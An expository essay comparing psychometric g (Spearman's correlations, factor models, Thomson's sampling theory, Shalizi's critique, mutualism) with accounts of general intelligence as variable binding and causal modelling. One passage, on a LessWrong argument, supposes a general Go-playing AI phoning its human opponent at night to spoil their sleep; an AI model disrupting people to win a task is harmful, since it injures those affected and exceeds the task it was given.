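# What general intelligence consists in: manipulating variables, understanding causes, and the psychometric g factor

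## Two questions asked under the name of general intelligence

The term "general intelligence" has two established meanings. In psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities, it usually means the *g factor*, or *g*, a quantity that researchers compute from the correlations between many people's scores on varied mental tests. The English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed the idea in 1904. In cognitive science and artificial intelligence, the term more often means a single mind's capacity to learn and solve problems in many domains, including ones that neither evolution nor a designer prepared it for. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes its name from this capacity.

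Psychometricians start by asking why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers who want to explain or build a mind ask what lets it learn and solve problems in unfamiliar domains. An answer to one question may not answer the other.

A study of differences can miss the most important part of a mechanism if everything in the study has that part. Suppose a dealer inspects five hundred used petrol cars and finds that those with good brakes also tend to have sound tyres, tight steering and a clean engine. This is probably because some owners look after their cars and others don't. Upkeep explains why the good features go together and why the dealer can guess the state of the brakes from the state of the tyres, but it doesn't explain how a car moves. All five hundred cars burn fuel to turn their wheels, and because they all do, this contributes nothing to the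 correlations.

### g as a summary of differences

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together across a set of cases. Among adults, height correlates strongly with shoe size but not with the last digit of a phone number. In Spearman's data, pupils' marks in French and English correlated at 0.67. LessWrong's *General intelligence*, a wiki article on an online forum about reasoning and AI, uses this example but wrongly says that English marks predict 67 per cent of the variation in French marks. The correct share is the square of the correlation, about 45 per cent.

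Scores on different mental tests all tend to correlate positively, even when the tests seem as different as vocabulary and mental rotation (picturing an object from another angle). Psychologists call this the *positive manifold*. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) refers to hundreds of studies that found it and says it may be the most replicated result in psychology.

A *factor* is a variable that researchers don't observe directly but compute to summarise or explain the correlations between observed scores. The dealer could compute one for the cars, a "general condition" score that draws on brakes, tyres and steering together. A test's *loading* is the strength of its link to a factor. French marks correlated 0.88 with Spearman's general factor, more strongly than they did with English marks. Two narrower factors will come up often. *Fluid reasoning* (Gf) is solving new problems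 with little help from prior knowledge, and *crystallised knowledge* (Gc) covers acquired knowledge and practised skills. g is the most general factor, and it usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the total variation in a diverse set of tests.

Researchers still disagree about what, if anything, g corresponds to in the mind or brain. Kovacs and Conway point out that algebra guarantees a general factor for any table of correlations with only positive entries. The factor therefore adds no evidence beyond the correlations used to compute it, and those correlations still need explaining.

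### Two accounts of a general mind

On one account, general intelligence consists in manipulating variables. A *variable* here is a placeholder, in a mind or a program, that can take any value of some kind, so that one rule covers all of them. In statistics, the word means a measured quantity. Anyone who knows that if A is older than B, and B is older than C, then A is older than C, can apply the rule to three strangers or three cathedrals. Someone who had only memorised pairs of ages would have to learn each new case separately.

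To apply a rule, a mind has to link each variable or role in it to a current value, which cognitive scientists call *binding*. "Ann lent Ben a ladder" binds Ann to the role of lender and Ben to the role of borrower. "Ben lent Ann a ladder" has the same people, roles and object but describes a different event, so a mind has to keep the links separate as well as form them. If it can do this with any contents, a rule it learned in one domain is available in all of them, which would help explain generality. It would not explain where the rules come from, or how a mind picks the right one for a given problem.

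Another account emphasizes understanding causes. A *causal model* represents which things influence which, well enough to predict the effect of changing one of them. For example, when a thermometer on the wall of a house reads high, the house is warm, so each fact predicts the other. But holding a lighter to the thermometer won't heat the house, while lighting the stove will change both. Setting a quantity from outside like this, instead of observing the value it happens to have, is called an *intervention*. Someone with a causal model can tell that the lighter won't heat the house without trying it, while someone who knew only the correlation would have no reason to expect that. The broader term *world model* covers any internal model that predicts how the environment changes, including in response to actions.

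The LessWrong article contains an argument, based on the board game Go, for why a grasp of causes should make a mind general. Its author is most likely Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, since LessWrong lists it among the best of his writing for Arbital, an encyclopedia project that closed in 2017. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, plans only over legal moves, but the final position on a real board also depends on how well the human opponent slept, what prize money was at stake and which computers the program ran on. A more general system with the same goal might think of telephoning the opponent in the middle of the night. To find that plan, it would have to know about both telephones and people's need for sleep. Chains of causes cross the boundaries between domains, so a planner that can intervene anywhere along a chain needs a model of every domain the chain passes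 through.

This thought experiment does not show how a mind would acquire or represent such models, but it gives a reason to expect breadth and causal understanding to go together in an agent that acts in the world. The argument is much weaker for a system that only proves theorems.

The two accounts overlap. To work out what the lighter would do, a mind has to give one variable in its model a new value while holding the rest fixed. This is binding applied to causes. But a system can have one ability without the other. A program can do algebra without representing what causes anything, and an animal might understand how one latch opens without being able to apply that understanding to other material.

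### Between people and within one person

An investigator could look for variable manipulation or causal modelling in a single mind, but not for g. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, denied in 1998 that it is a mental process or an operating principle of the mind, such as memory or perception. In a passage that Kovacs and Conway quote, he held that "a process could be discovered by observing one person", whereas discovering a factor takes a number of people.

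Jensen's remark depends on distinguishing *between-individual* claims, which are about how members of a population differ, from *within-individual* claims, which are about the processes inside one member. A relationship found between individuals can even be reversed within one of them. Fast typists often make fewer errors than slow typists because they have had more practice, but a given typist who speeds up will usually make more.

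Kovacs and Conway apply the distinction to an imaginary test-taker called John. Scores from many test-takers support the claim that if John beats most people at vocabulary, he will probably beat most people at mental rotation too. But the scores don't show that John used his general intelligence to answer both sets of questions, because he may have relied on quite different abilities that happen to be correlated in the population.

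One of their examples is the last survivor of a meteor's collision with Earth. This person would still remember, reason and make mistakes, and so would still have abilities and limits. But the survivor would not have g, because with only one person there are no differences between people, and so no correlations from which to compute a factor. The philosopher Devin Sanchez Curry (2021), in *g as bridge model*, makes the same point about measurement. g places people relative to others of their age and has no true zero, so it can show that someone does better than average but not that they are twice as intelligent as someone else. By contrast, psychologists can measure the capacity of one person's working memory, the ability to keep information in mind and work on it, without comparing that person with anyone else.

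People may still have a general ability, but evidence for it has to come from somewhere other than the correlations, and Kovacs and Conway think the other evidence is against it. Damage to one area of the brain can impair spatial abilities and spare verbal ones, and damage elsewhere can do the reverse. If people used the same ability for vocabulary and mental rotation, they argue, an injury could not impair just one of them. They also cite the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores from one generation to the next. Scores on some tests of fluid reasoning have risen by as much as 15 IQ points per generation, while scores on vocabulary and mental arithmetic have risen by 2 or 3 points in half a century.

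The argument from brain damage is strong against the idea that a single ability explains performance on every test. It is weaker against the more common view that each test draws on both a general ability and specific ones, because an injury might remove a specific ability and leave the general one intact. Kovacs and Conway acknowledge this defence but find it hard to reconcile with the neurological evidence as a whole. Jensen avoided the problem differently, by taking g to reflect a property, above all speed, that affects every mental operation, much as fuel quality affects a whole journey without being one of the car's parts. The proposed properties have explained only a little so far. One of the more promising, the integrity of the brain's white matter (the fibres that connect its regions), accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation in g.

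### Pigeons and chimpanzees

The LessWrong article focuses on what separates humans from chimpanzees, and argues that differences among people may be the wrong place to look when trying to build a general mind. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while humans can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Humans also learned to do physics and build skyscrapers, though evolution gave them no special instinct for either.

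The article draws a comparison with the first attempts to build a heavier-than-air flying machine. An inventor ought to ask how birds stay up at all. It would be odd to ask instead whether the speeds and turning circles of individual pigeons reveal a central "Fly-Q", a factor that predicts how well each pigeon flies. A Fly-Q might exist and be useful to a pigeon breeder, but all healthy pigeons have wings, so an inventor would learn little about what wings do from the correlations among pigeons. Similarly, binding or causal modelling could be essential to human thought and still contribute almost nothing to g, if nearly everyone has the capacity to roughly the same degree.

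The analogy depends on the assumption that what makes humans general is more like having wings than like the strength of the wing muscles. Muscle strength varies between pigeons and helps keep them in the air. Whether the main ingredients of human generality vary from person to person is an empirical question that the analogy can't settle.

The two meanings also lead to different ideas of what having more or less general intelligence means. Someone's standing on g is always a matter of degree, because it is a position among other people. A capacity need not be a matter of degree, and Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, treats general intelligence as a property that a system either has or lacks. The LessWrong article is more cautious, claiming only that humans are much more general than chimpanzees and noting that they learn to walk more easily than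 they learn calculus. A mind could also be weaker than a human's overall and still be general, so "general" and "human-level" should not be used as synonyms.

### Why g may still matter

The same article does count g as some evidence for a general capacity, since without general intelligence there would probably be no IQ either. It gives similarly modest weight to the career of John von Neumann, who outdid most of his contemporaries in several disciplines, and far more to the contrast between humans and chimpanzees. The strength of g as evidence depends on how likely the correlations would be without a general ability. Kovacs and Conway conclude from the mathematical literature that a single common cause is sufficient but not necessary to produce the positive manifold, which makes g rather weak evidence.

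Researchers who study animal minds face the same gap. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) argue in *The evolution of general intelligence* that a g factor in another species, especially a primate, needs independent validation before researchers interpret it as general intelligence.

Some AI researchers have gone further and set g aside altogether. Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel did so in 2007, arguing that AI projects have little interest in the psychological description of human intelligence. Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, call that dismissal premature. They distinguish projects that aim only at human-like behaviour, by whatever means, from projects that try to reproduce the mechanisms behind it. The second kind, they argue, cannot ignore a century of debate over whether the human brain contains a general mechanism.

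Serpico and Frixione then distinguish *psychometric g*, the statistical summary that most researchers accept, from *neurocognitive g*, a supposed brain mechanism that many neuroscientists reject. They allow that psychometric g, as IQ tests assess it, might help in judging whether a machine behaves intelligently. They advise against designing a machine around neurocognitive g, and expect general intelligence to emerge from many distinct processes. They want AI researchers to know the psychometric debate, partly to keep them from borrowing its most doubtful idea, neurocognitive g.

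Even the limited use they allow depends on correlations that psychologists have found among people, such as the one that lets a school infer from a pupil's vocabulary score that the pupil will probably cope with geometry. These correlations may not hold among machines. A program with an excellent vocabulary might be hopeless at mental rotation, and a high IQ score would then mean much less for the program than for a person.

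Curry defends g on other grounds. It predicts educational attainment and the complexity of people's jobs better than almost any other psychological measure. Curry nevertheless considers it a poor model both of any mechanism in the brain and of what people ordinarily mean by "smart". For Curry, g is interesting because it picks out roughly those mechanisms that matter to the ordinary notion and leaves out the rest. Curry also thinks the ordinary notion is itself comparative, since calling someone intelligent means saying that they solve worthwhile problems better than others do. If that is right, everyday talk of intelligence is closer to the psychometricians' question than to the question of how a mind works.

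Working memory is the most obvious possible link between the two questions. It lets a person hold representations in mind and manipulate them, which is close to what the variable account requires, and people differ in how much of it they have. Its capacity correlates with fluid reasoning at 0.6 to 0.8, according to figures Curry cites, but at only 0.3 to 0.6 with g as a whole and with crystallised knowledge. Some of the researchers who discovered the link between working memory and fluid reasoning now suspect that neither explains the other and that both depend on something else.

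## Correlations between people's test scores

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, asked whether the sensory tests then popular in psychology laboratories, such as telling two musical notes apart, were related to intelligence in everyday life. He tested 123 people in five groups. In one group, the 24 oldest children of a village school in Berkshire, he measured how finely each child could distinguish pitches, weights and shades of grey. He compared the results with a ranking of the children's cleverness at school and with two rankings of their common sense outside it, which he got by interviewing the two oldest children.

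Spearman had six measures for boys at a preparatory school that trained them mainly for Harrow: age-adjusted examination results in classics, French, English and mathematics, a pitch test, and a ranking in music. Among the 22 boys who took music lessons, all fifteen correlations between the measures were positive. They ranged from 0.40, between pitch and music, to 0.83, between classics and French.

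Spearman thought the true correlations were higher still, because random errors of measurement weaken any correlation. He corrected for this by dividing the correlation between two sets of measurements by a number that reflects how consistent each set is when the measurements are repeated. To check the method, he had a man and a woman each shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The numbers they hit correlated at 0.52. The man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74, and the woman's at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by √(0.74 × 0.36) gives almost exactly 1, the correct value, since both had aimed at the same bands.

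In the village school, the same correction raised the average correlation between the intelligence rankings and the sensory tests from 0.38 to about 1. Spearman concluded that what the intelligence rankings had in common was also what the sensory tests had in common. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 24 children. The result depends heavily on the average correlation among the three sensory tests, which was only 0.25 and is uncertain. If that average had been 0.40, the corrected correlation would have been about 0.8.

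Spearman's finding that proved more important was that the preparatory school's measures ranked in nearly the same order whichever measure he correlated them with. Classics had the highest correlations, followed by French, English, mathematics, pitch and music. He inferred that dissimilar subjects correlate only because they all draw, to different extents, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He put off the question of what this function was, and the words in brackets allow for more than one.

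To find how much a subject depended on the common function, Spearman squared its correlation with that function. Music had a correlation of 0.70, so he calculated that it was 49 per cent common and 51 per cent specific.

### The one-factor model

Spearman's idea amounts to an equation for each person's score on each test:

score = loading × g + specific part

The scores and g are each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1 across the people tested. The specific part covers everything that affects only this test, including luck on the day. It does not correlate with g or with the specific parts of other tests.

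On this scale, the correlation between two tests is the average, over all the people, of one score multiplied by the other. Multiplying out the two equations gives the two loadings times g squared, plus three terms that each contain a specific part. Across the whole group g squared averages 1 and the other terms average 0, so the correlation is simply the product of the two loadings. Four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 would correlate like this:

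| | Test A | Test B | Test C | Test D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading on g | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with A | – | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Correlation with B | 0.56 | – | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Correlation with C | 0.48 | 0.42 | – | 0.30 |

The tetrad test uses only the six correlations to check whether a single factor would explain them. Four tests split into two pairs in three ways, and for each split one multiplies the two correlations. Here the products are 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42, which all equal 0.168. If a single factor explains the correlations, the products have to match, because each is the product of all four loadings.

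The correlations also determine the loadings. The square of A's loading is 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42, or 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. For larger tables, factor analysis looks for the loadings that most closely reproduce all the correlations at once. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that g accounts for. Here the shares are 64, 49, 36 and 25 per cent, so g accounts for 43.5 per cent of the variance in the four tests together. In real sets of tests, the figure is usually 40 to 50 per cent.

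In real data, the products are only roughly equal. For Spearman's four school subjects, they are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. With only 22 boys, chance could easily produce differences of that size.

The one-factor model is a much stronger claim than the positive manifold. Suppose C and D were both vocabulary tests and correlated at 0.50 instead of 0.30. All six correlations would still be positive, and a computer would still find a general factor. But one of the three products would rise to 0.28 while the others stayed at 0.168, so one factor could not explain all six correlations. Passing the tetrad test doesn't prove that g is a single thing, because many independent processes could produce the same pattern, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916.

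The model also leaves each person's g uncertain. Someone who takes the four tests has four known scores but five unknown quantities, namely g and the four specific parts. The mathematician Edwin Wilson raised this problem in a review of Spearman's 1927 book, *The Abilities of Man*. In the example, the best estimate of g from the four scores would correlate with g at 0.89.

### From one factor to a hierarchy

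Tests that resemble each other tend to correlate more strongly than one factor allows, as in the vocabulary example. Spearman found a case of this in 1904. He calculated that what two Latin exercises had in common coincided only 74 per cent with what two French exercises had in common, so each pair also shared something specific to its language. He expected such cases only among very similar tests, but larger data sets, including those of the British psychologist Cyril Burt, contained too many for the one-factor model to fit.

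In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone dropped the general factor. From 56 tests he derived seven "primary mental abilities", including verbal comprehension, number, spatial visualisation and reasoning, and he treated them as uncorrelated. Other psychologists soon showed that his data were also compatible with a general factor. Thurstone later accepted that the abilities correlated with one another, which meant that psychologists could compute a further factor from those correlations.

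The result is a *hierarchical model*, in which tests load on group factors, such as verbal ability, and the group factors load on g. A test is linked to g only through its group factor, so if vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 on the verbal factor, and the verbal factor has a loading of 0.7 on g, then vocabulary correlates with g at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. In a *bifactor model*, each test loads directly on g and also on a group factor uncorrelated with g. Vocabulary could then depend mostly on g, and spelling mostly on a separate verbal skill. In a hierarchical model, every verbal test has to depend on g and the separate verbal skill in the same proportion.

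Researchers can also let the group factors correlate and leave out g. Kovacs and Conway point out that this model will usually fit the data too, because the hierarchical model is a restricted version of it. A hierarchical model that fits well is therefore a convenient description, but the fit alone can't establish that anything corresponds to g.

The most widely used scheme today is the *Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model*. Raymond Cattell, a student of Spearman's, divided g into fluid reasoning and crystallised knowledge in the early 1940s. He and his student John Horn later added other broad abilities, such as visual-spatial ability, speed and retrieval from memory, but put no general factor above them. John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets for a 1993 book and arrived at three levels of ability, with g at the top. The CHC model merges the two schemes. In it, memory span, the ability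 to repeat a list in order, is a narrow ability within the broad ability of short-term memory, which most versions place under g. Horn never accepted the top level and considered the general factor a mixture of distinct abilities.

### How much the general factor depends on the tests

Some critics, including the statistician Cosma Shalizi, have argued that mental tests all correlate because test makers choose ones that do. The makers of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery, an American set of 29 subtests, designed it to measure separate broad abilities and paid little attention to g. Yet all 406 correlations between its subtests were positive, according to *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blog post defending g. They ranged from 0.046, between remembering words and recognising incomplete pictures, to 0.728, between two tests of mathematics.

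Carroll reanalysed the battery and found loadings on g from 0.279 for incomplete pictures to 0.783 for applied mathematical problems, so g accounted for about 8 per cent of the variance in the first subtest and 61 per cent in the second. It also accounted for 59 per cent of the common variance, the part that subtests share. The usual figure of 40 to 50 per cent is lower partly because it is a share of all the variance, including measurement error and variance specific to single tests.

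The Woodcock-Johnson results make it hard to believe that g exists only because test makers want it to. But the test's makers still chose tasks they considered intellectual, and the correlations don't show which tasks should count as intellectual.

Horn also objected that if each battery has its own mixture of abilities, each should yield a different g, and there would be no single general factor. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, tested this on 436 adults aged 18 to 79, most of them twins who had grown up apart or the twins' relatives and spouses. The participants took 42 tests from three batteries that different psychologists had designed with different ideas of intelligence. The researchers fitted a separate hierarchical model to each battery and found that the three g factors correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

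Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard (2008), in *Still just 1 g*, repeated the analysis with 500 Dutch seamen and five test batteries, which included many tests of perception and dexterity but few verbal ones. The g factors correlated with each other at 0.95 or higher, except in comparisons involving the Cattell Culture Fair Test. This test consists of four very similar kinds of matrix problem, in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a pattern of shapes. Its general factor correlated with one of the others at only 0.77.

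These results are strong evidence against g being an artifact of the test battery a psychologist picks. They are weaker evidence that g is a single ability, since broad batteries may agree because they cover much the same abilities. The Culture Fair Test is consistent with this explanation, as its general factor presumably includes some skill specific to matrix problems. Carroll wrote that a general factor takes on the "flavour" of the tests that go into it.

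### The link with fluid reasoning

Fluid reasoning is the broad ability in the CHC model closest to g. Kovacs and Conway describe a review by Matzke, Dolan and Molenaar of 14 studies that compared the two factors. Most of the studies had too few participants to detect a small difference. The only study with enough participants found no difference between g and fluid reasoning, and neither did two studies that had almost enough. In the other studies, the two factors correlated at 0.93 to 0.99.

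This is the most suggestive psychometric result for the view that general intelligence consists in manipulating variables, since people solving new problems must rely mostly on working out rules and applying them. But a perfect correlation between two factors means only that people rank in the same order on both. It doesn't show that people use fluid reasoning when they define a word, because those who reason well may have learned more words over the years.

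Fluid reasoning is the broad factor nearest to g, yet tests of crystallised knowledge often have the highest individual loadings. *More than just 1 g* starts from this puzzle. When a group of Scottish adults took the revised Wechsler scale, a widely used intelligence test, vocabulary had a loading of 0.83 on g and copying patterns with coloured blocks had one of 0.70. Curry, on the other hand, says that the highest loadings tend to belong to fluid tests such as Raven's Progressive Matrices. Which test has the highest loading probably depends on which other tests are given with it, and the Wechsler scale of that time had no matrix problems.

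More complex tests generally have higher g loadings. Repeating a list of digits backwards is more closely related to g than repeating it forwards, and it requires people to rearrange what they hold in mind, as we would expect from the variable account. Kovacs and Conway warn, however, that "complexity" explains little by itself, because different ways of making a task more complex probably involve different processes. A reaction-time test, for example, correlates more strongly with intelligence if people have to pick the odd light out, match words by meaning, or remember something else at the same time.

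The strength of g also varies with the people tested. It accounts for more of the variance in groups of lower average ability than in groups of higher ability, a finding that goes back to Spearman. It also explains less of the variation in scores in countries that do better on international tests. If g were a fixed component of every human mind, it would not obviously vary like this, though it could if its effects were strongest where it was most limited.

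### Predicting success at school and work

The best evidence that test scores predict more than just other test scores comes from schooling. In *Intelligence and educational achievement* (2007), Ian Deary and colleagues studied more than 70,000 English children who took reasoning tests at age 11 and national examinations at 16. A general factor from the tests correlated at 0.81 with a general factor from the examinations.

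Kaufman et al. (2012) asked whether the general factor in cognitive tests is the same as the general factor in tests of academic achievement. They used two American samples, of 2,520 and 4,969 children and adolescents, who had taken both cognitive tests and tests of reading, writing and mathematics. The two factors correlated at about 0.83 on average, so they are closely related but not identical. They correlate partly because school examinations resemble mental tests, and schooling can itself raise test scores.

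Estimates of the correlation with job performance are lower and have fallen. For two decades the standard figure was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Much of that figure came from statistical corrections. Employers can only observe the performance of people they have hired. If they hired people with high scores, those people differ less in ability than the applicants did. This *range restriction* weakens the observed correlation, so researchers adjust it upwards.

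Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that the adjustment had been too large. Many of the studies had tested people already in their jobs, whom employers had usually not selected by the test in question, so there was often little range restriction to correct. Their revised estimate was 0.31, below their estimate of 0.42 for structured job interviews. In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that range restriction can be substantial in such studies too, and that it would be wrong to rule out correcting for it. In 2024 Sackett and other colleagues analysed studies from this century, with about 40,000 workers, and found an average correlation of 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after.

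If test scores and job performance are normally distributed and their correlation is 0.51, about 67 of every 100 people with above-average scores will also do their jobs better than average. At 0.31 the number is 60, and at 0.22 it is 57, compared with 50 by chance. The dispute about corrections is not over, but the newer studies suggest that 0.51 is too high for today's jobs. The dispute doesn't affect the stronger evidence about schooling, or the link between g and the complexity of the jobs people hold, as distinct from how well they do them.

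### What g might be a model of

Kovacs and Conway (2019) call the general factor an "illusion of explanation", because it looks like a psychological account of the correlations but is only a statistical one. They propose treating IQ as an index of specific abilities. On their view, an IQ score is like a consumer price index, which combines many prices and causes none of them, rather than a thermometer reading, which has a single cause, the temperature. Such an index can be stable and useful for prediction, so the general factor's stability and predictive value don't show whether it is a mechanism in the head.

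Researchers have looked for the mechanism directly but have not established what it is. Jensen came to believe that intelligence was the frequency of oscillations in the brain, but Curry notes that brain imaging has not supported this. Rex Jung and Richard Haier had more success in locating a network of parietal and frontal regions (towards the back and front of the brain) that people use when they take IQ tests. They suggested that an efficient network leads to a high score. However, this only shows where to look, because many different things could make a network efficient.

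Curry proposes that g is a *bridge model*. A scientific model usually represents one thing, but a bridge model represents the relationship between two and leaves out whatever in each has no bearing on the other. For g, the two things are the mechanisms of thought and what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. g leaves out how the mechanisms work, except that together they produce positive correlations. It also leaves out the parts of the everyday idea that the tests don't capture, which vary from culture to culture. g therefore represents the overlap between what minds do and what people in a test-taking society value.

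This gives Curry an unusual explanation of why g predicts success. Schools and employers reward people for accomplishing things that others value, not for having efficient mental processes for their own sake. Curry therefore expects g to predict success better than a direct measure of any mental process would, and concludes that its predictive power doesn't show that it measures a mental process well.

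Curry's proposal explains how g can be worth studying even if no single mechanism produces it. But its main prediction is hard to test. If g predicted school results better than working memory capacity does, this might only be because an average over many varied tests contains less error and covers more skills than a measure of one process. The proposal also assumes that several interacting mechanisms produce the correlations, which the correlations alone can't establish.

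Correlations between test scores can't reveal what all the test-takers have in common, because a correlation depends only on how far each person's scores are from the average. If everyone gained 20 points on every test, the averages would rise by 20 and the correlations would stay the same.

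## Models that yield the same correlations without a general ability

Scores on mental tests could correlate for several different reasons. People might have different amounts of a general ability that they use on every test. Alternatively, different tests might draw on some of the same abilities from a large set of separate ones, or separate abilities might help one another grow. In either case, researchers would find a general factor even though nobody had a general ability.

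### Why a general factor always appears

If all the correlations between tests are positive, the weighted sum of scores that varies most from person to person has only positive weights. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the variance.) The variance of the sum contains a term for every pair of tests, which is twice the product of their weights and their correlation. Two weights of opposite sign make that term negative, so changing all the negative weights to positive ones never lowers the variance. The sum also correlates positively with every test, since every test correlates positively with everything in the sum.

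This sum is the first principal component, which is closely related to the general factor. Kovacs and Conway cite an algebraic proof that the general factor behaves the same way.

The share of variance the factor accounts for is hardly more informative, because it mostly restates the average correlation between tests. If every pair of tests correlated at 0.4, each test would have a loading of √0.4, and the factor would account for 40 per cent of the variance. In *g, a Statistical Myth*, Shalizi (2007) generated a thousand tables of random positive correlations among five imaginary tests. A single factor accounted for 47 per cent of the variance on average, about as much as g does in real batteries, even though no ability had produced the correlations.

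A rival to g therefore has to produce the positive manifold itself, and preferably Spearman's consistent ranking of the tests too.

### Thomson's bonds

Godfrey Thomson supposed that the mind contains a great many elements, which he called bonds, and that each test uses a sample of them. A person's score is the sum of their strengths in the bonds that the test uses. The bonds are independent, so a person who is strong in one is no more likely to be strong in another.

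Suppose there are N bonds, each with a variance of 1. A test that uses a share p of them has a variance of pN. Two tests can correlate only through the bonds they have in common, and if each test draws its bonds at random, they will have p₁p₂N in common on average. The correlation is then

r = p₁p₂N ÷ √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

Suppose there are 1,000 bonds, and Test A uses 640 of them, B 490, C 360 and D 250. A and B share about 314. Dividing this by √(640 × 490), which is 560, gives a correlation of 0.56. The other pairs have correlations of 0.48, 0.40, 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30, so the results exactly match the earlier four-test table produced by a single g. Each test's loading is the square root of its share of the bonds, so the table passes the tetrad test perfectly. But only about 28 of the 1,000 bonds are used in all four tests, and they are no more important than the rest.

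Under the one-factor model, A's loading of 0.8 means that A depends heavily on general ability, while under Thomson's model it means that A uses many bonds. Kovacs and Conway cite a mathematical result that no statistical method can tell the two models apart.

Thomson did not believe that mental elements add up like this. He had applied Spearman's formulae to throws of dice to see whether they would produce a general factor where there was none. Random sampling has faults as a literal account of the mind. It produces only one factor, whereas real verbal tests, for example, have something extra in common. Jensen added that forward and backward digit span must share many elements, yet they correlate less with each other than vocabulary does with copying block patterns. Raven's matrices are also hard to explain, because such a narrow test should use few elements and have a low loading on the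 general factor, but its loading is high. These objections count against random draws of equally important elements. They are weaker if tests of the same kind draw on the same part of the pool, or if some elements matter much more than others.

### Shalizi's critique and a reply

Shalizi simulated a version of Thomson's model with 11 tests, as many as the revised Wechsler scale had. Each test drew at random on a pool of 500 shared abilities and also had up to 500 of its own, which made 2,766 independent abilities. When 1,000 simulated people took the tests, one factor accounted for 48 per cent of the variance, and a second was unnecessary by a standard statistical check. Only three of the abilities contributed to all 11 tests. The 48 per cent was higher than usual, since the average over a thousand new draws was 29 per cent, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

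Shalizi concludes that using factor analysis to find causes is like telling the time from a stopped clock. The answer may be right, but the clock is no evidence for it. The heritability of g doesn't show that g is a real trait either. Height and the level of triglycerides (a kind of fat) in the blood are both heritable, so their sum is heritable too, but nobody would take that sum for a real trait.

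*Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blog post written in reply, makes its strongest case against Shalizi's further claim that tests correlate because test makers choose ones that do. The Woodcock-Johnson battery is one of several counterexamples. The makers of the Cognitive Assessment System rejected g and set out to measure four separate processes, but researchers later could not distinguish their battery's general factor from that of a newer version of the Woodcock-Johnson. The psychologist Jean Piaget designed tasks to study how children's reasoning develops, not to rank the children. When 150 children did 27 such tasks, the loadings on a general factor ranged from 0.32 to 0.80. That sample included a disproportionate number of children with mild intellectual disabilities, which raises correlations, but the examples together are too varied for Shalizi's claim to be right.

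The reply is less convincing when it treats the agreement between batteries as evidence against sampling. It assumes that batteries with different tests would draw on different abilities and so have different g factors. But if all the tests draw at random on one pool, the correlation between two tests is √(p₁p₂) whether they come from the same battery or different ones. The g factors would then correlate perfectly, much as the three g factors from twins raised apart did. The reply also cites US Air Force studies in which tests of specific abilities added little to g in predicting performance in training and on the job. This would also follow from Thomson's model if jobs draw on the pool as randomly as tests do.

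The reply allows that sampling could be true. It points out that height is only the combined length of many bones, yet people still differ in height along a single scale. It regards the choice between sampling and a unitary g as, in many ways, "a distinction without a difference". That may be so for a school that wants to predict marks, but the distinction matters a great deal to someone asking whether a mind needs one ability or many to be intelligent. Shalizi's main argument, that the correlations can't settle this question, has not been refuted.

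### Abilities that help one another grow

In 2006, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, borrowed an explanation from ecology. Suppose that lakes with good water also tend to have more plants and more kinds of animals. An ecologist would not have to assume a general "lake factor", because each of these things might help the others to flourish. Similarly, a better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient. The researchers call this *mutualism*, and they model it with an equation for the growth of each ability:

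dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ sets how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is its capacity, the level at which it would stop growing without the influence of other abilities. The first part describes an S-shaped curve that flattens out at Kᵢ. The second part adds the growth due to every other ability j, which depends on the coupling Mᵢⱼ. Growth rates and capacities differ from person to person, while the couplings are the same for everyone.

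An ability stops growing when the right-hand side reaches zero. Dividing by aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ then leaves xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. For two abilities with the same coupling M in both directions, this means

x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + Mx₁

and solving the pair gives

x₁ = (K₁ + MK₂) ÷ (1 − M²) and x₂ = (K₂ + MK₁) ÷ (1 − M²)

If the two capacities are independent and each has variance V, each numerator has variance V(1 + M²). The covariance between the numerators is 2MV, because both contain K₁ and K₂. The divisor is the same for everyone and cancels out, so the correlation between the abilities is 2M/(1 + M²). At M = 0.3 it is 0.6/1.09, or 0.55.

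With M at 0.3, a child with a capacity of 10 for reading and 5 for arithmetic ends up at 12.6 in reading and 8.8 in arithmetic. A child with a capacity of 5 for each would reach 7.1 in both. The first child is better at arithmetic entirely because of a greater capacity for reading.

The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities, giving the abilities independent capacities and couplings of 0.05 between them. The abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted them well. With stronger couplings inside four groups of abilities and weaker ones between groups, the simulation produced a hierarchy of factors like that in real test data. High scorers in such a population need not have anything in common. One may score high because of an exceptional capacity for language, another because of memory, and a third because of having no weak points.

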